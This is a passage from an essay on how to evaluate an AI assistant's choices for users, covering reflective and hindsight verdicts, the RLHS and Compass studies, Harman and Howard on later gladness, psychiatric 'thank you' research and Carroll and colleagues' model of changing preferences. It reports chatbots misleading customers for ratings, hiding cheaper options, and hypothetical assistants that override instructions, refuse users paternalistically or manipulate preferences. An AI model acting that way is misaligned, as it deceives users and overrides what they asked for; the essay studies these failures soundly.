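A developer can avoid much of this by using the reflective verdict only as a signal. Suppose the standard is how healthy and satisfied Alice is over the next year. Calm then matters if calm people predict their later health and satisfaction better than hungry people do, which researchers can test. The developer must then defend that standard, and Alice might reasonably ask who decided that a year of good health matters more than the dinner she wants now.

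### The order in which she learns things

Even if we agree on the idealisation, it may lead to more than one verdict. Railton suggests that the change from A to A+ could consist of many limited changes in belief. We can often roughly predict the effect of one such change. If Lonnie learned the consequences of drinking milk, he would no longer want to act on his craving. By adding up enough of these steps, we might predict what A+ would want. But this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which Railton admits is "a big 'if'".

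A made-up example shows how the reflective test could fail. Alice's attitude to fast food starts at zero on a scale where positive numbers favour it. She reads two essays, one on the pleasures of eating, worth +1, and one on living with chronic illness, worth −1. She gives only half weight to anything that contradicts the view she has already formed. If she reads about pleasure first, she ends at +0.5 and approves of the burger. If she reads the same essays in the opposite order, she ends at −0.5 and disapproves.

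A reader who discounts opposing arguments is arguably not ideal, and if she gives both essays full weight, she ends at zero in either order. But the order of people's experiences can shape them without any faulty reasoning. If Alice spends a month learning to cook before a good burger place opens nearby, she may never take much interest in it, whereas if the burger place opens first, she may never take up cooking. Neither history contains an obvious mistake for the idealisation to remove.

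Yudkowsky sees a similar problem in the choice of method. He leaves open whether different satisfactory definitions of volition would develop into different self-consistent end points or all arrive at roughly the same one. It is reasonable to hope that they converge, but nobody has observed a fully informed person, so nobody has seen whether two who started in different places would agree.

An assistant may be able to use the conclusions that most routes of reflection share, even if the routes don't converge completely. Perhaps every version of Alice, whatever she reads first, objects to a diet that would damage her heart, and the versions disagree only about the occasional burger. The assistant could then rely on the shared objection and let her decide about the burger. Yudkowsky recommends something like this for humanity. He wants the AI to keep options open where the future depends on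 decisions people have not yet made.

### Estimating what she would say

A system has to infer the ideal Alice's verdict from the actual Alice. It might prompt her to deliberate and see what she concludes. It might record the long-term preferences she states and compare her later choices with them, or use a model of her to predict what she would say after reflecting. Railton points out that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect them. He does not think this justifies scepticism about a person's interests, but it does mean that measuring Alice's preferences can change them.

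*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a system that prompts people to deliberate and predicts their judgements. In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples on a small grid was behaving respectfully towards other agents. In the second, nine people decided what an autonomous car should do in dilemmas where either choice could harm someone. Participants first explained their judgements of a few examples. A language model then guessed which features they were using, suggested others they might consider, and prompted them to respond. Participants who changed their minds could repeat this part, as seven did in the first study and one in the second. The system then presented a case where its prediction of the person's view was uncertain and asked for their judgement.

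After the dialogue, which took 16 to 18 minutes on average, participants labelled 50 scenarios. The researchers gave the conversation to a language model and measured how well it predicted labels for unseen scenarios. They compared this model with one that had examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on the labels.

| What made the prediction | Respectful behaviour | Car dilemmas |
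|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on all participants' labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column gives balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The dialogue improved the language model's predictions in both studies, though the second result was borderline significant. For the car dilemmas, 30 ordinary labels did better than the conversation, and pooling everyone's labels worked nearly as well, probably because the participants agreed more. Reflection seems most useful here when people's views differ a lot and the system has few examples to learn from.

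The percentages measure how well a prediction matched what people said after a short conversation. Some participants reported that the model's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. They gave their labels afterwards, so the model that had read the dialogue may have done better partly because the dialogue included the discussion that changed their minds. Testing whether the labels were close to the participants' reflective verdicts would have required, at a minimum, varying the suggestions and their order and checking whether people still gave the same labels.

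*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that relies more on recorded preferences. It works on YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid, and the extension prompts them to add to or refine these preferences while they scroll. It removes videos that match an "avoid" preference. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the last 48 hours match a "see more" preference, it finds suitable ones and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab, so that YouTube recommends more. When YouTube is slow to respond, the extension puts matching videos directly into the feed. The user's clicks still influence what comes next, but now the written preferences do too.

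Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full system. The other seven could also write preferences, but they had to leave the feed to do it and remember to realign it when it drifted, and one forgot the system existed.

People with the full system refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. Videos they had said they wanted made up 49.3% of their feeds, against 20.3%, and 58.7% of their watch time, against 21.0%. They also felt more in control. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how much content they saw that they had asked to avoid, the part of the study closest to Alice's request. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive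 because the sample was small and came from a university population.

The number of refinements shows that people will reconsider their preferences if the prompt appears where they are already looking. The feed results show that the system can make a feed follow what people have written, though this is partly to be expected because the system inserts the videos itself. Neither result shows whether people would keep their written preferences after longer thought. Participants wrote mostly about topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants, and much less about the pace of the feed or compulsive use. Barua and colleagues think prompts within the feed draw people's reflection towards whatever is on the screen. Someone who would conclude after longer thought that she should watch half as much may not reach that conclusion by answering questions about the next video.

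A simulation of Alice could in principle take into account more facts than she would ever sit through in a real conversation, but it would be hard to check. A developer can test short extrapolations by having the model predict what Alice will say after breakfast, or once she learns about a drug interaction, and then asking her. Accurate predictions would give some reason to trust slightly longer extrapolations of the same kind. They would be weak evidence of what Alice would say if she knew everything, since knowing everything might change her in ways these tests don't reveal.

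For one dinner, the assistant may need to take only small steps towards ideal conditions. It can tell Alice about the drug interaction and remind her of her earlier instruction before she decides. But it cannot make her calm at seven in the evening, so it has to predict what she would decide if she were calm, or rely on what she told it at breakfast.

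## The hindsight verdict, given after the results are known

An assistant that cannot work out what a calm, informed Alice would say could wait and ask the real Alice later. Three months after she ordered the burger, she knows facts she could only guess at that evening, such as how she slept and what her doctor found at the next check-up. She also knows what the evening was like, which is hard to learn in advance. For a bigger choice, such as taking a new job, knowing what it is like may be most of what she needs. Sobel doubted that a fully informed adviser could hold in mind what many different lives are like, but Alice, looking back, only has to remember the one she has lived.

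The hindsight test has to specify when Alice gives her verdict, because her answer may change over time. She may love the burger at eight o'clock, feel sick at midnight and have forgotten the whole thing by the weekend. A developer who wants data quickly will ask early, so a harm that takes a year to appear will never count against the assistant. But after a year of other meals and illnesses, Alice may be unable to tell what the burger did. Her values may also have changed, and some users will have stopped answering.

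### Good decisions with bad results

The question also has to specify whether she is judging the decision or its outcome. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, describes a parent who plays the slot machines with a child's modest college fund and quadruples it. The child may later be happy to have the money without thinking the parent was right to gamble it. Suppose a second parent spreads the same amount over cautious investments, and an unlikely crash wipes out half of it. That child has good reason to regret the result, though the decision was sensible. If a researcher asks the two children only whether they are glad about what happened to the fund, the gambler gets the better score.

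The researcher could instead ask whether the parent decided well, given what anyone knew at the time. But the children would then have to set aside the main thing they learned in hindsight. They would still have some advantage, because they know what it is like to need the money and may have found out that the parent ignored a warning, but the rest of their new knowledge would be a distraction.

Collecting more verdicts reduces the effect of luck, up to a point. If the slot machine quadruples the fund one time in five and otherwise takes all of it, the average fund shrinks by a fifth and four children in five are unhappy, so a survey of many families would show that the gamble was a bad one. Rare disasters are harder to detect. If an assistant saves each user $100 by cutting their insurance, and one user in a hundred then suffers an uninsured loss of $20,000, the average user is $100 worse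 off. But if the lucky users rate the assistant 5 out of 5 and the unlucky ones rate it 1, its average rating is 4.96. A more careful assistant that saved nobody any money would be unlikely to be rated as highly.

### Showing raters the results

Waiting for real results is slow, and exposing people to bad ones to collect training data is hard to defend. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes simulating the results and showing them to raters before asking for a verdict.

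The argument for a hindsight verdict starts from the premise that advice is only as good as what happens when people follow it. Someone who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. It can therefore earn a high rating by making a bad television sound good.

Liang and colleagues express the difference with two quantities. Let θ be the user's preferences, s the actual state of the world (including what the television can do), and z her state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z; θ) is the total utility she can expect, measured by θ, if the world is in state s and she acts as someone in state of mind z would. Then

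foresight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from the user's beliefs, b(s | z)

hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from a world model's beliefs, P(s | w)

A world model is a system that predicts what will happen, and w is the information it has. The user's state of mind appears in both lines because it affects what she buys. In the first line it also affects how good she thinks the purchase is. Suppose a chatbot leaves her 95% sure that a television has the resolution she needs, when it does not. A suitable set is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. The foresight value of buying it is then 0.9, while the hindsight value is −1 if the world model is accurate.

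Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even when the world model gets facts wrong, because the developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The world model's mistakes then don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

They also prove a result about how much of the future a rater needs to see. Suppose a rater compares two ways of advising people after seeing N steps of what follows. The estimated difference in utility is then off by at most

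γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. If γ is 0.9 and r_max and r_min differ by one point, the limit on the error is 9 when the rater sees no results, about 3 after ten steps and about 0.05 after fifty. N is the number of steps that pass before the rater gives a verdict, and in ordinary RLHF it is zero. The proof is less reassuring about slow harms than it may seem, because an illness that appears at step 200 is discounted so heavily that it adds little to the error.

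### What the simulated customers bought

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the full list of details, so the user had to ask about them. Some details were missing even from that list, which gave the chatbot an opportunity to make them up.

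The researchers scored each choice by its "true utility". Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing a product that lacks the feature the customer needs scores −1. A suitable choice scores the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price the customer paid. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and two of the three televisions on offer have it, at $1,438 and $1,860. She scores 1 for choosing the cheaper of these and about 0.77 for the more expensive one. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback steered her to the third television, at $1,010, by claiming that it had 8K resolution, though its listing did not give the resolution.

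A larger language model played the customers during training. It compared conversations from two shops and chose the one with the better service. The researchers trained the chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons in each setting. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer judged straight after the conversation. With "partial hindsight", it judged only after making its shopping decision and learning whether the item met its requirement. The table gives the shopping results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, under two training methods. PPO uses a reward model, and DPO learns directly from the comparisons.

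| Training | Customers' satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The first chatbot's customers were almost as satisfied as the scale allows, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction kept rising while true utility fell. The same happened in the restaurant and course settings, where training with hindsight improved true utility substantially. The simulations did not have to be very accurate, since true utility under PPO was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model supplied them.

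The benefit also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

### The same test with people

These customers were simulated, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each participant got a shopping task with a stated requirement, asked one of two chatbots questions, and decided whether to buy. The researchers had generated the chatbots' answers beforehand. Participants then rated the service. After that, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, while non-buyers received no new information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

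| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Judged by the first row alone, the chatbots look equally good. But people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with their true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, while they did for the other chatbot. This is good evidence that the present verdict can fail to reflect a large difference in the quality of advice, and that a single fact about the result can reveal it.

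However, the experiment is very different from three months of experience. Half the participants finished in under five minutes, so their hindsight verdicts came moments after their present ones. The researchers told them what to want, and nobody lived with a television. With this kind of hindsight, people know the outcome but not what it is like. That is probably enough for judging screen resolution, but much less adequate for judging a new job.

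Partial hindsight also leaves out the options the customer didn't choose. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the machines had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 machine did. The customer bought it, and the racks did adjust. That choice scores about 0.81 on the researchers' measure, but a buyer who never learns about the cheaper machine has no reason to regret the purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight can still encourage a chatbot to hide prices. They also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the rater full information, but that information is rarely available in real life.

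### What simulation leaves uncorrected

The foresight value and the hindsight value use the same θ, which represents the user's preferences. Liang and colleagues assume that the chatbot does not know these preferences at first and that the conversation does not change them. Their method therefore corrects for manipulated predictions but not manipulated preferences.

Suppose Alice's assistant tells her that a burger is low in salt. She orders it, the simulation shows her the real figure, and she gives the assistant a low rating. Now suppose the assistant says nothing false but spends several weeks joking about people who worry over their diets, until she cares less about her health. The simulation shows her the same salt figure, and she doesn't mind. The developer has kept the world model away from the conversation, but Alice, who gives the rating, took part in it, and the method asks her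 to consider both the conversation and the result. If her preferences are endogenous, meaning that the assistant's choices produced them, showing her more of the future will not reveal that influence.

This difference in concerns also explains why Liang and colleagues call the feedback in ordinary RLHF immediate, while Carroll and colleagues call it retrospective. Carroll and colleagues focus on which version of the person judges, and by the end of a conversation, the conversation may already have changed her. Liang and colleagues focus on what the rater knows, and she has not yet seen any results. A method could fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

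### "I'll be glad I did it"

Even an assistant that could predict Alice's hindsight verdict perfectly might be wrong to follow it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work, which looks like good reasoning. She then imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one now, she will love the child and will not wish that she had waited, so the same reasoning seems to imply that she should have a baby now.

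Harman sets aside cases where a person is glad afterward only because she was misled, or because a drug made her unreasonably delighted with terrible choices. The young mother is thinking clearly and knows the facts, including that waiting would have made her life much easier. She still prefers a world that contains her child, and Harman thinks this preference is entirely reasonable.

The girl's reasoning seems to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you have good reason to think that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you will be in at least as good a position to judge it then, you should prefer it now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with at least as much evidence, you will reasonably believe that a bridge is unsafe, you should probably believe it today, because the bridge's safety doesn't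 depend on when you ask. But what a person can reasonably prefer may change when she comes to love someone. The girl does not yet have a particular child to love, so she doesn't have the mother's reason for being glad.

Harman's diagnosis also explains why the reasoning worked in the case of the paper. Working that evening made things better, which was both why she should work and why she would be glad she had. So her predicted gladness was good evidence about what to do, even though it was not what made working the right choice. The mother's gladness, by contrast, comes from love, and she would have loved a child born ten years later too.

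The same thing could happen to an assistant's ratings. Suppose it signs Alice up for a dull, overpriced cookery course and she meets her future husband there. She will be glad she went for the rest of her life. Her gladness is sincere and well informed, but it is not evidence that the assistant is good at choosing courses.

Harman concludes that being glad of a choice later is usually a reason to think it right, but other facts can defeat that reason. She gives a partial list of such facts: the gladness would be unreasonable, or it would come from misleading evidence, from love or attachment, or from the person's inability to identify with who she would otherwise have become. The last applies to a man considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. He is a little lazy, likes to challenge authority, and doesn't mind either trait. The army would make him tough and respectful, and he would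 then value those traits. In Harman's view, his future approval does not show that he should join.

### Glad whichever way she chooses

Perhaps the fault in the girl's reasoning is simpler than Harman thinks. If she waits and has a son in her twenties, she will be glad she did that instead. By her reasoning, she should then both have a baby now and wait, which is impossible. One could respond that both choices must be reasonable when a person will be glad either way. Harman rejects this because having a baby at fourteen is still a bad idea, however happy the mother will be to have that child.

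The girl also cannot settle the matter by asking which choice would make her more glad. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary stops at four, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. If she has a fifth, she will love the child so much that she cannot bear to imagine it not existing. She would therefore be more glad after the worse choice. A developer who trained an assistant to maximise how strongly people later approved would face the same problem, because attachment produces stronger feelings than prudence.

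Another suggestion is that nobody should justify an act by a fact that will be true only because of the act. Harman answers that this rule would miss cases, if there are any, in which a person would reasonably regret the right choice because it had left her with some aversion, but would be glad if she had avoided that choice. Either way, she would prefer to have avoided it, so her preference would mislead her even though it did not depend on her act. But Harman has no clear example of such an aversion and leaves open whether any exist, so this answer is weaker than her others.

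Howard thinks the mistake is to look at only one option. She writes about decisions made for other people, chiefly by parents, which are closer to an assistant's position than Harman's cases are. She uses a supposedly true story about an old French circus clown who was grateful that his father had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the father had predicted this gratitude, it would not have justified what he did.

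Howard's remedy is to predict the person's attitude under each option and check whether that attitude is reasonable. An option has support if the person would reasonably be glad of it and reasonably regret the alternative.

| Choice | Attitude if done | Attitude if not done | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper instead of seeing a film | Glad | Regretful | Working on the paper |
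| Breaking a son's legs to make him a clown | Glad, but perhaps only as a way of coping with having fewer options | Glad | Leaving his legs alone |
| Giving a deaf baby a cochlear implant | Glad | Glad | Neither |
| Going to school, for the bored boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth* | Wishes he had stayed at home | Wishes he had gone | Neither |

Harman and Howard disagree about the case in the third row. Harman assumes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, and uses parents who decline an implant as a second example of people who will reasonably be glad of a choice that was wrong. Howard doubts that anyone has shown that being deaf is worse, and notes that many Deaf people would deny it. When the comparison gives no answer, the parents have to decide on other grounds, and Howard does not conclude that they can't go wrong.

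Harman trusts predicted gladness unless there is a reason not to, while Howard distrusts it until someone compares it with how the person would have felt about the alternative. She thinks even the case of the paper depends on this comparison, since Harman might have been glad either way if the alternative had been an evening with an old friend. Howard's caution seems right for a developer who reads hindsight ratings, because the ratings come only from people who got what the assistant chose. To learn what they would have said if the assistant had chosen differently, the developer has to find similar people who took the other course, or have the assistant vary its choices at random where little is at stake.

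Harman's argument also applies to when the verdict is given. In an example she takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a patient faces either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, he would choose the Sunday operation. But if he wakes up on Sunday unable to remember which he was due to have, he will hope it was Saturday's, because then it would be over. Harman thinks both preferences are reasonable. People who judge late may therefore give less weight to suffering that is already over, and an assistant that relied on their verdicts would have too little reason to spare them that suffering.

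### Patients who are grateful later, and patients who are not

Psychiatrists have long had to ask whether people come to approve of help they refused. Many clinicians believe that patients admitted against their will later feel grateful. This idea is known as the "thank you" theory or, in *Coercion in psychiatric care*, the "thank you" test. It assumes that acute illness keeps patients from seeing that they need treatment, so they should see it once they recover. Unlike people who write self-binding directives, these patients need not have agreed to anything in advance.

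A review cited in *Coercion in psychiatric care* found that between 33% and 81% of patients later considered their involuntary admission justified or their treatment beneficial. That range is too wide to confirm or refute the theory. Researchers worded their questions differently across the studies and asked them at different times.

McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016), in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, analysed the EUNOMIA project's data on 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. Three months after admission, interviewers reached 1,353 of these patients and asked them to rate the admission from 0, "entirely wrong", to 10, "entirely right". Of those who answered, 62.6% rated it above the midpoint.

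A third of the patients gave no answer at three months. The share approving would fall to 42% if all of them disapproved and rise to 75% if all of them approved. Neither extreme is likely, but patients who resent their treatment may well be the ones who avoid a researcher's call. Fewer than half of the eligible patients had agreed to take part.

Approval varied by country and by how long after admission patients were asked. With an eleventh country, Slovakia, included, 55% of respondents thought after one month that their admission had been right, and 63% thought so after three months. At three months the share ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and differences between countries remained after researchers allowed for patients' diagnoses and symptoms. In a separate English project with 1,570 eligible patients, researchers interviewed 778 soon after admission and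 396 of those again a year later, when only 40% thought the admission had been justified. So approval doesn't simply grow as the illness recedes, although the studies' different hospitals and dropouts make their figures hard to compare.

In the English project, patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to say a year later that their admission was justified. So how people feel at the time is some guide to what they will say afterwards, even when they are very unwell. Clinicians who expect patients to be grateful later therefore have a reason to take their complaints seriously during treatment.

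McLaughlin and colleagues found that patients who had received forced medication were less likely to approve of their admission later: 57.7% did, against 64.6% of other patients. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for symptoms and country. They found no such difference for seclusion or physical restraint. Staff may have forced medication on patients who would have disapproved anyway, so this does not show that the medication changed their minds. But the result fits the distinction between judging an outcome and judging the process that led to it.

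A patient can also accept that treatment was necessary without being thankful for it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a study of two South African hospitals, two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had been admitted. In *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, participants mostly had a negative view of inpatient treatment, but many acknowledged afterwards that it had been necessary, particularly for restoring their nutrition. Such a patient can consistently say that her admission was right and that she is not grateful for it, so her verdict may depend on which question a researcher asks.

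*Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of qualitative studies, found that some patients saw their time in hospital as necessary protection and others saw it as a violation of their autonomy. One patient, who had no parents to look after her, described the admission as her first experience of care. *Coercion in psychiatric care* reports a study in which 51% of committed patients said at follow-up that they had been "violated as a person" during their stay.

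The "thank you" theory is therefore true of many patients and false of many others. It is also hard to test fairly. In the South African study, patients with good insight were more likely to be pleased about their admission. Some of this apparent support for the theory comes from the insight scale itself, which also counted whether patients recognised their need for treatment. And if clinicians attribute every later complaint to continuing illness, nothing a patient says can count as evidence that the clinicians were wrong.

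These studies also lack Howard's comparison. They followed people admitted to hospital but didn't record whether similar people whom doctors had left at home were glad of that. Some of those people would have recovered and been relieved to have avoided the ward, while others might have died and been unable to answer. Without that comparison, a 63% approval rate doesn't show that admission was better than staying at home. Whether later approval could justify treating someone against their will is a further question.

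An assistant might refuse Alice the burger on the grounds that she will thank it later, but it should not be confident that she will. Clinicians have training, face far more serious needs and can watch their patients for weeks, yet more than a third of the patients who answered at three months did not think the clinicians had been right. An assistant with only two typed messages to go on should expect to do worse.

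### How memory alters the verdict

Later verdicts also depend on memory, which is biased in known ways. Once people learn how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, and may even misremember their own forecasts. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It makes it hard to judge a decision separately from the luck that affected its outcome. The child of the cautious investor may sincerely believe that anyone could have seen the crash coming. If Alice's burger makes her ill, she may think the assistant should have known, although no check available to it would have revealed the risk.

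People also tend to remember the option they chose as better than it was and the ones they rejected as worse, a bias called choice-supportive memory. This should raise Alice's later approval of the assistant most when she regards the choice as her own. If the assistant persuades her to have a salad and she later recalls it as her idea, she will tend to remember the salad as better than it was. An assistant that flatly refuses to order the burger can't count on this effect. Training on hindsight verdicts could therefore reward persuasion over refusal even when both lead to the same dinner.

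Before the order goes through, the assistant could write down what it knows, what it has told Alice and what she expects to happen, then show her the note when it asks for her verdict three months later. This would make it harder for her to believe that she had known the outcome all along. It would help less with choice-supportive memory, because the note records what she expected of the salad but not how the burger would have been.

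## How an assistant's choice can produce its own approval

Showing Alice the results of a meal does not help if the assistant has changed what she cares about, and this problem affects much more than hindsight ratings. The assistant has to favour one of her conflicting desires. If it favours the same one for months, its choice changes her, and the changed Alice then judges whether it chose well. She may sincerely approve, but she might have approved just as sincerely if the assistant had favoured the other desire.

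Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story by supposing that a developer trained her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant ignores her first instruction and supports her unhealthy habits. She ends up truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave that instruction might be horrified.

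Suppose the assistant had coached Alice instead of soothing her. It refuses the burgers, suggests recipes and praises her progress, and after a year she likes vegetables and is glad that it refused. The coached Alice and the soothed Alice would each disapprove of how the other had spent the year. Both choices are self-validating, meaning that each changes Alice into someone who approves of it, so her approval can't settle which one the assistant should have made. Most people would probably prefer the coaching, and they may be right, but they must be relying on something else, such as her health or her first instruction.

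Harman's young mother would also have been glad whichever choice she made. Alice's case is worse in one respect, because the developer rewards the assistant for winning her approval. This reward favours whichever change in her is easiest to bring about, and talking her out of worrying about her diet is probably easier than making her enjoy lentils.

Other choices are self-undermining, meaning that they change a person into someone who disapproves of them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his assistant could motivate him. If the assistant motivates him, he becomes a poet, finds he dislikes the life, and scores every further step of it −10.

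A developer who collects hindsight ratings will at least learn of Derek's complaint, but it doesn't prove that the assistant chose badly, since he wanted to write poetry even at the cost of his happiness. Similarly, a tutor might raise a student's standards so far that the student is embarrassed by the essay they wrote together. His low opinion of the essay would be a result of good teaching. Training an assistant on later approval would discourage this kind of teaching and encourage the assistant to soothe people instead.

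### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues use the DR-MDP to study the problem. It extends a standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process. At each step in the standard model, the assistant takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps.

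A DR-MDP has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- Θ, the cognitive states she could be in, each written θ.
- A, the actions open to the assistant.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and Alice from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score Alice gives that step when she is in cognitive state θ.

An action can therefore change Alice as well as her fridge. She can also score steps from when she was in a different state, so once soothed, she can score a refusal from last year.

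Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. A policy that is best according to all of them is a natural choice. Alice's case is ambiguous, because the soothed and coached versions of her would rank the policies differently.

Carroll and colleagues argue that an engineer can't avoid the ambiguity by treating Alice's cognitive state as another fact about the world and using one reward function that takes it into account. The engineer still has to choose which version of Alice's judgment to use, and scoring each step by her state at the time is already one such choice.

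### Three ways to add up the scores

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an assistant in this position, three of which come closest to the three verdicts. Write R(t | θ) for the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. The assistant then maximises the expected value of one of these sums:

real-time reward = R(0 | θ_0) + R(1 | θ_1) + … + R(H−1 | θ_{H−1})

final reward = R(0 | θ_H) + R(1 | θ_H) + … + R(H−1 | θ_H)

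privileged reward = R(0 | θ\*) + R(1 | θ\*) + … + R(H−1 | θ\*)

Real-time reward resembles the present verdict because the person scores each step by what she wants at the time. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time pursue roughly this objective. Unlike a present verdict on a single choice, though, real-time reward adds up her scores across many steps, so later approval can make up for an objection at the first step.

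Final reward resembles the hindsight verdict because the person as she is at the end scores everything that came before, but the end may come very soon. To fit ordinary RLHF to this objective, Carroll and colleagues treat each fragment of text as a step and assume the annotator's view shifts as she reads, which they admit is a stretch. Because θ_H covers both knowledge and desires, the formula can't distinguish an Alice who is better informed from one who has merely been worn down.

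Privileged reward resembles the reflective verdict. The designer picks one cognitive state, θ\*, as the correct one and uses it to score every step. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as privileged reward. But the formula doesn't require θ\* to be a wise state, so a designer could also pick Alice's state when she is hungriest. Their analysis also mostly covers states that a person could actually reach, and Alice presumably could not become ideally informed.

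These matches assume that the system can infer the person's cognitive state from what it observes, that people change in similar ways, and that training covers enough of their possible states. If these assumptions fail, a reward model mixes the opinions of many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues compare the result to privileging the reward of a cognitive state, θ\*, that nobody chose and that perhaps nobody has ever been in.

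### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at +10 and showing him the theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores doing nothing at −100 and showing him the theories at +100. In either state, he applies his current scores to every step, including those when he is in the other state.

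Over three steps, the objectives give these totals:

| Objective | Show conspiracy theories every time | Do nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +30 |
| Final reward | +300 | +30 |
| Privileged reward, natural Bob as judge | −300 | +30 |
| Privileged reward, influenced Bob as judge | +300 | −300 |

The last two rows show that the best policy for one Bob is terrible for the other, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

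Under real-time reward, if the system influences Bob, the natural Bob scores the first step and the influenced Bob scores every step after that. With a horizon of one step, influence totals −100 and doing nothing totals +10. With two steps the totals are 0 and +20, so the system should still leave him alone, but from three steps onwards it should convert him. Under final reward, it should convert him even with a horizon of one step. The system shows Bob a single batch of conspiracy theories, he becomes a believer, and his new score of +100 for that step is counted instead of the natural Bob's −100.

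Final reward can also encourage careful timing. In Derek's case, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then stop encouraging him. By the time he gives his verdict, he has apparently gone back to dreaming of being a poet and is delighted with all the poetry he has written.

Carroll and colleagues use another example, with exactly the same numbers, to test whether the assistant should always side with the natural self. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates the nudges, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people who object to Bob's conversion would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. But no objective that uses only the states, actions and scores can favour nudging Diana without also favouring Bob's conversion,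 because the two cases are identical in those terms.

A reader could fairly object that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on such omissions, but doubt that a designer could include everything relevant for an assistant that deals with every part of a person's life. Soothing and coaching raise the same problem, because a developer could get identical ratings from the two versions of Alice.

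### Whether better numbers would help

A defender of real-time reward might say that Bob's scores must be wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for him, the natural Bob should object by more than 100 points, and by even more if the change will last for years. Carroll and colleagues answer that this would let the natural Bob set his score to win. The influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two would keep outbidding each other.

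The defender also has to assume that 100 points from one Bob is worth the same as 100 points from the other. This assumption can lead to strange results even when a person's different selves agree. Suppose an assistant can put someone in a generous mood, in which she scores everything 20 points higher:

| Her state | Score for being left alone | Score for being influenced |
|---|---|---|
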